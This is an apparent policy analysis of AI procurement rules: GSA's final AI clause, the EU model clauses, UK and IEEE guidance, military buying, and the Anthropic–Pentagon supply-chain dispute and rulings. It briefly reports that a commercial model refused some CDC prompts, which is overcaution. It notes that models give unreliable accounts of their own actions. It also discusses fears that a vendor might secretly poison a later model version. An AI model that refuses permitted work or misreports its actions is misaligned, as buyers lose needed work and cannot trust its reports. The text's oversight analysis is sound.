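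Burr & Forman noted that the draft appeared soon after the government ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. That order followed a dispute over the Pentagon's demand to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes. Because the March terms are gone, a vendor's usage policy probably applies again wherever it does not conflict with the rest of the clause. The benefits agency therefore has to read that policy before it buys and ask the vendor to remove any limit that would block legitimate work.

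### What the final provisions let a buyer enforce

A provision can set a standard, demand evidence, require notice or give a remedy. The final clause contains some of each.

| Final provision | What it gives the buyer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, objectivity and admitting uncertainty | Standard, mostly of effort | None |
| Vetting of AI subcontractors | Standard of effort | None |
| Records of that vetting and statements from subcontractors | Evidence | None |
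| Documents and testing methods on request | Evidence | None |
| Automated government tests | Evidence | None |
| Report of a change that weakens safeguards or performance | Notice | 7 days |
| Report of a material violation of the clause | Notice | 72 hours |
| Suspension | Remedy | None |
| Payment towards shutting the system down | Remedy | At most 25 percent of the order |

All three numbers concern time or money, and none limits how often the model may be wrong. The main standard for the model's output requires the vendor to "use reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model for accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. A vendor breaches this standard by not trying hard enough, so a bad result does not prove a breach.

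Suppose the agency gives the system 1,000 claims that each lack a required fact, and the system invents the fact in 120 of them. The agency's own requirement allowed no more than 50, so the system failed. Under GSA's clause, the agency would have to show that the vendor had trained or configured the model unreasonably, and most of the evidence for that is inside the company. Comparing the vendor with its competitors would not settle whether the vendor was unreasonable either, because leading models differed enormously in how often they guessed in Artificial Analysis' tests, and it would be hard to say which developers had failed to make a reasonable effort.

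The sentence also contains a firmer requirement, that the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A claim with a missing document is plainly incomplete. The agency could argue that the duty to acknowledge uncertainty is absolute, while the vendor would reply that "reasonable efforts" governs the whole sentence. Either reading is possible, and an agency that had put a number in its order would not have to argue about it.

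The soft wording makes sense because no vendor can honestly promise that a language model will always be accurate, and an absolute duty would favour companies that sign without worrying whether they can comply. The clause also covers everything from chatbots to document tools, so GSA could not have set one error rate for all of them. BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to limit the neutrality duties to commercially reasonable efforts and to have contracting officers tailor the clause to each contract. Tailoring would help buyers too, because only the agency placing the order knows which errors do the most harm.

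### Tests, notices and remedies

The right to run tests is probably the most useful provision for safety, because commercial contracts often don't include it. In the March draft, GSA asked for access to the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so that testing would catch problems caused by a particular host or setting. The vendor would also have had to provide tools for running the government's tests automatically.

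That draft allowed the government to keep its tests secret, even from the vendor it was judging. BSA asked GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead. Secrecy stops a vendor from tuning its system to only the test claims, but a vendor that can't see how the agency marked its answers can't point out a mistake. The benefits agency could keep the test claims secret while publishing the marking rules and the pass mark.

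The notice provision can leave an agency unaware of a harmful change for a week or more. A vendor has seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens guardrails or behavioural limits, or makes the system less accurate. In the March draft, the seven days began when the vendor identified the change, which could be long after it took effect, and a vendor that did little testing would identify few changes. If an agency receives 1,000 honest claims a day and an update raises the rate of wrong flags from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, the system could wrongly flag 70 extra people before the notice arrives, even if the vendor notices the change at once.

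The agency gets much better protection from its own rule that the vendor may not change the model until the new version passes the acceptance tests. A notice is still worth having for changes the vendor did not plan or did not understand.

The 72-hour rule for material violations covers more kinds of failure than the March draft's incident reports did. Those reports concerned information security incidents as federal law defines them, such as a leak of claimants' records. If a model had wrongly stopped 1,000 payments without a breach, that would probably not have counted. Under the final text, the agency could argue that the vendor must report such a failure if it broke the clause, but the agency would again have to show that the vendor had not made reasonable efforts. The agency would not need that argument if the order itself also required a report whenever the system exceeded the error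 limit.

Suspension is the strongest remedy because the final text lets the government suspend a model "at any time", without first proving a performance problem. This works well in an emergency if the agency still has enough caseworkers to process claims by hand. But the vendor risks having its product suspended for a poor reason.

The 25 percent cap is less important than it looks because, as Will describes it, it applies only to the cost of shutting the system down, which might include moving records to a replacement. On a $4 million order, the vendor would pay up to $1 million towards that cost. The agency could presumably still claim the extra price of a replacement under the ordinary rules on termination for cause.

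### Suppliers behind the main contractor

Many companies that sell AI to the government did not build the underlying model. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, that company would have been responsible for the developer's compliance with the whole clause, even though it used the model under a click-through agreement it could not negotiate. Such a company can refuse the contract or promise something it doesn't control.

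In June, GSA tried to impose duties on the developers directly. Its second draft would have passed duties down the entire supply chain to firms that might have no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The contractors' association PSC (2026) objected that such duties were unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An Nvidia executive argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

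GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument. Under the final text, a subcontractor is a firm that supplies something for the contract and handles government data. This makes sense for privacy, because a firm that never sees the agency's files can't leak them. It works less well for reliability and behavioural limits, which depend heavily on how the developer trained the model. If an integrator runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer may never handle government data, and the clause would then not require the developer to report faults.

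The main contractor remains responsible and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. It must also document the vetting and collect statements of compliance. The benefits agency can at least check whether those documents exist and whether anyone tested the model before signing them. An integrator that runs its own copy of a model can also promise not to change it, a promise that a company renting access to someone else's constantly updated model may be unable to make.

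*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies also feared GSA would exclude open-source AI altogether. In the final text, main contractors do not have to pass the rules on foreign control down to fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as the weights. Models released with only their weights get no such exception. The distinction is sensible in principle, since outsiders can examine a fully open model much more closely, but it doesn't establish that either kind works well on benefit claims.

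### Why the buyers chose truthfulness and neutrality

Some of GSA's priorities came from a July 2025 executive order, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The March draft spelled out these principles. A model had to be truthful, prioritise historical accuracy, admit uncertainty and be a neutral tool that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

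The White House budget office turned this and earlier policy into buying instructions in two memos. In M-25-22, from April 2025, it told agencies to include certain terms in their AI contracts, and GSA wrote its March draft to carry out that guidance, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. M-25-22 mostly covers ordinary commercial risks, such as who owns the government's data and whether an agency can leave a vendor. In M-26-04, from December 2025, the office applied the executive order's principles to purchases of language models and asked agencies to obtain documents that help them judge compliance. In October 2026, the Pentagon issued contract templates specifying the same two properties, truthfulness and neutrality.

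These are important properties, but neutrality is unusually hard to write as a contract requirement. Two reviewers can agree that a system wrongly flagged an honest claim and still disagree about whether its summary of housing policy was ideological. Under the March wording, a vendor might also have worried that officials would call it ideological to correct a model that wrongly flagged one ethnic group more often than others. The benefits agency's paired test, which changes only a claimant's name and place of birth, measures one kind of bias without requiring anyone to define neutrality.

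GSA removed most of the neutrality language from the final clause. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman responded, "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She acknowledged that the executive order limited what GSA could do, and said the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

The clause no longer lists the "unbiased AI principles", but vendors must still supply documents and testing methods tied to them on request. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital rights group EFF, supported testing for bias but did not know what that phrase meant, and feared that officials could use it to exclude content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought an official could still use the accuracy wording to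 pressure a vendor, but considered the shorter text a better balance.

Vague wording is a more serious problem when the agency can also suspend a model at any time. An agency that can't define a breach will struggle to prove one in court, but it can still stop using the product, and a vendor that depends on federal sales may change its model to avoid that. A vague requirement can therefore still give officials leverage in private negotiations, which is bad for safety because the pressure depends on what they happen to care about that year.

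Industry was less satisfied than these critics. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Ross Nodurft, who directs the Alliance for Digital Innovation, welcomed many improvements but said several areas could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

The firmest duties in the March draft concerned data. Vendors could not use government data to train their models, had to keep it separate from other customers' data, and had to certify in writing at the end of the contract that they had deleted it. They had to make only commercial efforts to ensure truthfulness. GSA is a general buying office, and a ban on training with government data suits almost any product, while a limit on wrong fraud flags suits very few. Neither White House memo sets an error rate, so the agency placing the order has to choose one.

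### What the benefits agency still has to write

GSA's March draft required vendors to provide a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". At a minimum, a system had to summarise its intermediate steps, explain why it sent a task to a particular model, and link to the sources it used with relevant excerpts. These minimum items help staff see what the system did, but none requires a caseworker's approval before a payment stops or sets how quickly staff must be able to stop the system or reverse a decision.

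Models' reports of their own actions are not reliable, so the agency should settle disputed claims using logs that ordinary software keeps of each file opened and each action taken, rather than summaries written by a model.

The same draft required vendors to use "reasonable effort" to let the government try a major new version alongside the old one for 30 days before replacing it, or a minor version for 15 days. Checking the agency's test on 2,995 urgent claims took about 1,000 hours. Six caseworkers working full time could finish that in 30 calendar days, but finishing in 15 days would take about twelve. Agencies and vendors could shorten or lengthen these periods in individual orders, but they could not change the oversight minimum that way.

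Will's account of the final clause mentions neither of these provisions. The agency should put both in its order, where it can also make them fit its own work:

> No payment shall stop until a named caseworker has approved the stop. The vendor shall give the agency access to each new version of the model at least 30 days before replacing the old version. If the new version wrongly flags at least 48 more honest claims than the old one on the agency's 10,000 test claims, the vendor shall not replace the old version without the agency's written approval. These requirements prevail over the vendor's terms.

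The test set contains 9,500 honest claims, so 48 more wrong flags would raise the error rate on those claims by about half a percentage point. With a threshold of 48, either side can count wrong flags instead of judging whether a change is "material". The agency would still apply the 1 in 100 limit to every version, because a vendor could otherwise add 47 wrong flags with each update.

The order also needs a separate sentence allowing testers hired by the agency to attack the system. GSA's clause reserves a right to run "automated assessments", which doesn't cover a 200-hour attack by human testers. Without that sentence, a vendor whose standard terms forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards could object to the work.

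## What do other AI buying rules require?

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 lets each agency choose its own error rate, as do the best-known rules and guides outside the United States. These differ on who should write the requirements. Under the European Union's model clauses, the buyer writes them, using headings from the EU's AI law. British civilian guidance tells buyers to describe a problem and let vendors suggest solutions. Britain's Ministry of Defence has a directive for its own staff, and IEEE 3119, an international standard, gives buyers a process to follow.

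| Instrument | Is it binding? | Does it set error limits? | Evidence that buyers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses (2025) | Only if the buyer puts them in a contract | No, the buyer fills them in | The Commission asked for pilots, but no public evaluation is known |
| Australian model AI clauses | Only if the buyer puts them in a contract | No | No public evaluation is known |
| UK civilian guidelines (2020) | No | No | No public evaluation is known |
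| JSP 936 (UK defence) | On the ministry's staff, but not directly on vendors | No, it has five risk levels | The ministry has reported on staff and processes |
| IEEE 3119-2025 | Only if a law or contract adopts it | No | No public evaluation is known |

### The EU model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a template that a public body can attach to its main contract. The AI Act's "high-risk" category covers uses that can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The Commission describes the template as a working document, not its official position. According to its *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, the Commission also offers a lighter version for other AI and a commentary on both.

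| Subject | What the supplier must do | What the buyer still has to write or choose |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce foreseeable risks, test before delivery, keep documents up to date | The pass marks |
| Data | Use relevant and representative data, and check it for bias | A list of data sets and who may use them |
| Records | Build in automatic logs and hand them over when the contract ends | Whether to have live access to the logs |
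| Human oversight | Let staff understand, override, reverse and stop the system | The specific measures (optional) |
| Accuracy | Achieve an "appropriate level" | Every number |
| Audit | Cooperate once a year and after any substantial modification | What happens after a default |

The risk management clauses are the most detailed. The supplier must consider foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and must test the system in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. However, the supplier also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas under the Pentagon's MIL-STD-882 a government official has to accept that risk.

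The supplier also decides when delivery has happened, because the clauses define delivery as the moment the supplier informs the buyer that the system meets all agreed conditions. The clauses contain no acceptance test, so the benefits agency would have to put its own in the main contract and make payment depend on the result. It would also need its usual sentence giving the safety requirements precedence over the vendor's licence, because the template has no such rule.

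The definition of a system's "intended purpose" is unusually good for buyers because it includes the uses that the supplier describes in its sales materials and statements. A vendor that advertised its product for disability claims could not easily argue later that it had meant only housing claims. But the definition covers only what the system is for, so a buyer that wants to rely on an error rate in a brochure still has to put it in the contract. The buyer should also correct a mistake in the template, which refers to Annex B for the buyer's description of the purpose but provides the space for it in Annex A.

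The data clause suits a system that the supplier trained itself. According to a drafting note, the clause is based on the assumption that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data. A company that rents a language model and connects it to the agency's claims files usually can't see what data the developer used to train the model. The company could describe the data it added, but any promise about the rest would be a guess. The agency would learn more about bias from its own paired test.

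By default, the buyer receives the full logs only when the contract ends. It can demand proof of compliance at any time, but an agency investigating a wrongly stopped payment in the second month should choose the live-access option.

### Oversight and behaviour

The oversight clause sensibly requires that staff be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and stop the system in a safe state. The supplier must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The clause does not require a person to approve a decision before it takes effect, so a system like Michigan's, which automatically accused people of fraud, could arguably comply if staff could reverse the accusations afterwards.

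*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) suggests turning each ethical principle into a requirement and then into a contract clause. In its example, a case-handling system must let a human operator override every recommendation, and must log both the recommendation and the final decision. A tester can check both requirements in an afternoon. The benefits agency could also use the logs to compare how often each office disagrees with the system. The example lacks an approval step, so the agency would need to add one.

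The EU template has no heading for behavioural constraints. The closest is Annex H, which requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter how the system behaves. It doesn't cover a manager who tells the system to treat ethnicity as grounds for suspicion, because the manager is an authorised user. The agency would have to add a clause against such instructions itself.

### What an audit can achieve

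The audit terms are stronger than those in most commercial AI contracts. The buyer can interview the supplier's staff, visit its premises, bring in an independent auditor and publish the conclusions. The buyer pays for the auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, unless the audit finds that the supplier failed to meet its obligations. An honest supplier therefore has little reason to object to an audit, and the risk of losing the fee gives a careless supplier some reason to fix problems early.

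A supplier that misses the audit report's deadline for correcting defects is automatically in default. But the wording is open to dispute, because the duty to correct defects applies when the supplier fails to meet its obligations "under this article", which is the article on audits. A supplier that cooperated fully with the auditors could argue that its poor error rate breaches a different article. A separate clause would still require it to correct the error rate immediately, but failing to do so would not automatically put it in default under that clause. The agency can avoid this dispute by replacing "this article" with "these clauses".

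An update triggers an audit only if it counts as a substantial modification. To count, it must be a change that the supplier's original assessment did not plan for, and it must affect compliance or the system's purpose. If the supplier planned monthly model updates from the start, it could say that none of them counts. The agency could still use its annual audit, but an update in February might go unexamined until the following January. The agency's own rule that every new version must pass the acceptance tests applies regardless of what the supplier planned.

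The supplier must compensate the buyer for third-party claims over intellectual property, data protection or "equivalent rights". A claim by someone who lost housing support because of a wrong flag might not fit any of those categories. General liability is a matter for the main contract.

### Who fills in the blanks?

The template's annex on accuracy contains one instruction: "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." The procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the accuracy article "an empty shell". The annexes on transparency and human oversight are blank, and the one on robustness is almost blank.

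Sanchez-Graells expects most buyers to fill the gaps by citing technical standards, negotiating with the vendor or asking bidders to propose their own accuracy terms. In each case, somebody other than the buyer writes the requirement. A template that looks like requirements-pull can therefore produce much the same contract as capability-push, and officials may wrongly believe they have dealt with safety. Sanchez-Graells also argues that the few buyers skilled enough to complete the annexes would not have needed the template.

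The last point seems too harsh. A buyer who knows which errors matter may still forget to ask for logs or the right to interview staff, and the template supplies both. The benefits agency could copy its existing limits into the annexes in a day. But the criticism is right about an agency with no limits to copy. The library of worked options that Sanchez-Graells suggests for each annex would help such an agency more than another revision of the clauses. Sanchez-Graells would also have an independent authority approve public purchases of AI.

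There is little evidence about what buyers do with the template. On its *Procurement of AI* page, the European Commission invites public bodies to pilot the clauses and send feedback, but it gives no results there. *It's Just a Wild, Wild West*, which draws on interviews with buyers, providers and procurement experts in the UK and EU, found that AI-specific approaches to procurement "remain immature". That finding covers public buying in general, so it can't show whether contracts work better with the clauses than without them.

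### The delay to the AI Act

The clauses largely restate what the AI Act will require of suppliers of high-risk systems, so that buyers can hold suppliers to the same duties by contract. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed the Act's own duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by purpose, including decisions on eligibility for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

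For months, a European benefits agency that signs a contract in early 2027 could therefore enforce these duties only through the contract, except where other laws, such as data protection law, also require them. The template helps because it sets out the duties in its own words and applies them from delivery. An agency that wrote only "the supplier shall comply with the AI Act" might find the supplier owed it very little until December.

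Once the Act's duties apply, a regulator can act against a supplier even if the buyer does nothing. That would matter in a case like Horizon, where the Post Office had reasons not to look for faults. But the regulator will not know that this agency needs fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent claims to go astray, so the contract will still have to state that limit.

### Civilian guidance in Britain and Australia

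The British government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) are closer to capability-push. They advise civilian departments to focus on the problem instead of a specific solution, and to talk to suppliers early. They also advise departments to assess their data before they start and to avoid systems whose workings nobody can explain. This advice would have helped a buyer like Indiana, which chose its welfare model before it chose a supplier. But the guidelines don't require contracts to set an error limit.

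Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers model clauses for suppliers that deliver an AI system and for suppliers that use AI while doing other work, such as a consultancy that writes the benefits agency's new guide for caseworkers with a chatbot's help. If the chatbot invented a rule in that guide, caseworkers could reject hundreds of honest claims, and the EU template would not apply because it covers only systems that the supplier delivers. Under both the Australian clauses and the EU template, the agency has to supply its own measure of acceptable performance.

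### Britain's defence directive

JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, applies to all defence projects that include AI. Staff must rate each system's risk on a five-level scale and define the conditions in which it should work. They must test it across those conditions, including at the limits, and with inputs the designers did not intend. The directive also requires monitoring after delivery and new assurance whenever somebody modifies the model.

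The instructions in JSP 936 are good, but they are addressed to the ministry, so a vendor can ignore them without breaking its contract. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) found that the requirements on monitoring and modified models have not yet become concrete contract terms. For example, JSP 936 calls for monitoring "at an appropriate rate". A contract would have to specify how often that is, who pays, and what result obliges the vendor to act. The ministry's standard contract conditions have a similar gap because they were written for patents, designs and technical documents rather than model weights and training data.

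CSIS recommends publishing the minimum evidence required at each risk level and agreeing in advance what would trigger retraining. It also wants a neutral third party to hold model weights and training data, so that the ministry could recover them if a supplier failed or refused access. That would make a threat to end the contract more credible.

Another CSIS proposal would separate routine updates, such as retraining on recent data for the same task, from material changes that need full approval. Full approval for every update could leave troops with an outdated model for months. But someone has to classify an update as routine before anyone has measured its effect, and a model that improves overall can still behave worse in one respect. Running a short, fixed set of safety tests on every update, and requiring full approval only if the results change, would avoid relying on that classification.

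The ministry has begun to carry out the directive. Each of its main organisations has nominated a senior officer for responsible AI, and in November 2025 the ministry launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena to compare models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. These steps show activity inside the ministry, but no public evaluation shows that the directive has changed what vendors promise or how often their systems fail. Faster procurement is also putting more pressure on the directive. Since April 2026, software and AI have had a three-month fast-track process, whereas the ministry previously took an average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million.

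### The six steps of IEEE 3119

IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also publishes technical standards, issued IEEE 3119-2025 in May 2025. It runs to 177 pages and costs about €167, according to the sales page for the standard from IEEE (2025). The IEEE Standards Association's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* lists six processes. The benefits agency could apply them like this:

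1. **Problem definition.** The agency establishes why honest claimants wait nine weeks, whether AI is likely to help and how much risk it will accept.
2. **Solicitation preparation.** It writes AI-specific requirements into its request for bids, for example on data transparency and on adapting to new regulations.
3. **Vendor evaluation.** It scores each company on how well it governs its AI, including whether it tests its models and reports faults.
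4. **Solution evaluation.** It judges the product itself, ideally on its own past claims.
5. **Contract negotiation.** It turns the risks it has found into duties, each with a measure and a remedy.
6. **Contract monitoring.** It keeps checking the error rate, the logs and any new risks until the contract ends.

Separating the third and fourth steps is valuable because a company with excellent policies can still sell a poor product. The order of the steps also helps, since an agency that has recorded its acceptable risk before meeting vendors is less likely to lower its standards for an impressive demonstration. But the standard only describes a process, so two agencies could follow every step and still accept very different error rates, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

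It also covers only commercial products bought under a formal contract. In 2021, the IEEE Standards Association's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement* described a plan that included systems governments build themselves or develop jointly with companies, but the final text gives no specific guidance on either. An AI project run like Phoenix, where the buyer and IBM extensively rebuilt a commercial product, might therefore fall partly outside it. A free pilot could also fall outside it, since there may be no formal contract.

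In a chapter on the draft standard, Waters and Miller present it as a complement to existing laws and discuss the difficulties of sandbox testing, which means trying a system in a controlled setting. Waters chaired the group that wrote the standard. IEEE sells a self-paced course that takes four to five hours and includes 26 tools, among them risk registers and scoring sheets for vendors. Neither the chapter's abstract nor the course description contains evidence that agencies using the standard buy safer systems.

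### Faster military buying

Military buyers have the most detailed public commitments on responsible AI and the strongest reasons to buy quickly. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines how Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom handle both the commitments and the urgency. It draws on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop. The three countries are illustrations, so the findings may not apply elsewhere.

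Ukraine has moved furthest towards capability-push. Military units can buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones and surveillance software. A unit that needs a drone next week can hardly wait for a long specification. This system comes close to Plummer's proposal that soldiers decide which AI to trust. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details of it are public. In 2024 Ukraine's digital ministry said it did not intend to propose any regulation of AI in defence.

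The United States' Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, buying them through the Defense Innovation Unit's commercial solutions openings. Pentagon policy still required realistic testing and senior approval for autonomous weapons. A 2022 plan also called for standard contract language on independent tests, performance monitoring and what to do if a system could not meet the department's ethical principles. Goussac and Boulanin could not establish how this guidance works on such a short schedule.

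Britain capped new programmes at five years for equipment and three for digital systems, and made staged delivery the default. Its 2024 procurement model adds expert checks at the start of each programme but includes no guidance on how to incorporate the ministry's commitments on responsible AI.

In all three countries, the study found that how states carry out these commitments in faster procurement "remains difficult to establish". Secrecy may explain part of this, since defence contracts are often confidential and could contain strict terms. The finding is therefore weak evidence that such terms are missing, but it does mean that outsiders can't check for them and that a small vendor can't know what safeguards a ministry expects until negotiations begin.

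Goussac and Boulanin argue that states can buy AI both faster and responsibly if they design procurement for both. For instance, regular talks with suppliers could make officials explain why they need AI at all. Goussac and Boulanin also acknowledge the risk that industry will use those talks to shape the requirements. They give no case in which closer collaboration led a ministry to reject an unnecessary system, so their argument on this point is untested.

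International law requires states that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions to determine whether a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances. The protocol does not define "new", so it is unclear whether a software update to a targeting system needs another review. A contract could still require the vendor to supply test results and documents for review after every update that affects targeting.

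The study's most useful recommendation is for states to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. Vendors could then design for those requirements instead of discovering them during negotiations. Publishing them is risky in defence, because an enemy could learn how often a system fails and under what conditions. A ministry could reduce that risk by publishing the test method and the required confidence level but giving the exact error limits only to cleared bidders.

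## Who decides how a model may be used?

Even a buyer that publishes its limits in advance can receive a product with limits it did not write. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the federal court for the Northern District of California, describes three layers of limits on the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. Separate software monitors for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy that lists forbidden uses.

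Suppose the benefits agency buys a system built on a model like this. The agency's contract bars the system from using ethnicity as a ground for suspicion, and so do the vendor's usage policy and safeguards. The three limits may read alike, but different people control them.

| | Limit in the agency's requirements | Limit in the vendor's usage policy | Limit built into the product |
|---|---|---|---|
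| Who can enforce it | The agency, against the vendor | The vendor, against the agency | The product applies it automatically |
| Who can change it | Both sides, or sometimes the agency alone | The vendor, unless the contract fixes the policy | Usually the vendor, with new software or a new model |
| Who can waive it | The agency | The vendor | Usually the vendor, by supplying a different version |

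The agency's own requirement does little to restrain the agency. If a new director decides that sorting claimants by ethnicity would save money, the agency can waive the requirement and ask the vendor to reconfigure the system. The vendor's policy does restrain the director, which makes it valuable to claimants, but the vendor can drop the policy to keep a customer. Claimants usually can't enforce the requirement or the policy themselves.

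A vendor also writes its limits for customers in general, and they can suit a public body poorly. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. The CDC had never requested this limit but needed the vendor's help to change it, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

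### From prototype to ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version called Claude Gov. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its public one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

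The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In an AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. As Tillipman points out, he also told it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". That wording could cover filters and trained refusals as well as contract terms.

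Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, exchanged draft terms from December to March. Anthropic wanted a limit on autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, and a mistake could kill people. It also wanted a limit on surveillance, arguing that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

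They also disagreed about exceptions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that account is right, it was the weakest part of Anthropic's position, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company's approval. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

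On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from government systems on security grounds. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

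The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

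OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users were boycotting OpenAI. This public pressure changed the agreement's terms within days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal was "rushed" and published amendments on 2 March.

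### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
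| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a hearing before punishing it. She also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, which she read as covering covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Government lawyers conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing other business with the company.

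Much of Lin's ruling depends on how the Pentagon runs Claude. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To update Claude, Anthropic must supply a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many technology suppliers could try something similar, and that only Anthropic's public criticism set it apart.

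The appeals court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The court weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the exclusion. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused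 an essential contract term, and that the company had a fair chance to object afterwards.

To reach that result, the majority had to decide whether "manipulate" implies bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a technology trade association, explains that the majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with hostile actors who use deception. She objected that the majority's reading covered any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

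Part of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws, since "any person" can include a friendly American company much more easily than "an adversary" can. But the judges also drew different conclusions from the same events. Lin noted that the CDC had been using the commercial model and that Anthropic fixed the problem. In a conversation with a software supplier, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Lin's account is more convincing about what Anthropic had done and could do to a model already in use. The majority was more convincing about the next model, because tests before deployment can miss a refusal that appears only in unusual conditions.

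If the majority's reading stands, the Pentagon has grounds to exclude a military supplier that can enforce limits on how its model is used, but limits the supplier can't enforce may not protect anyone. Civilian buyers should be affected less, because the law requires an agency head to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. A benefits agency could hardly make those findings about a vendor whose product won't sort claimants by ethnicity.

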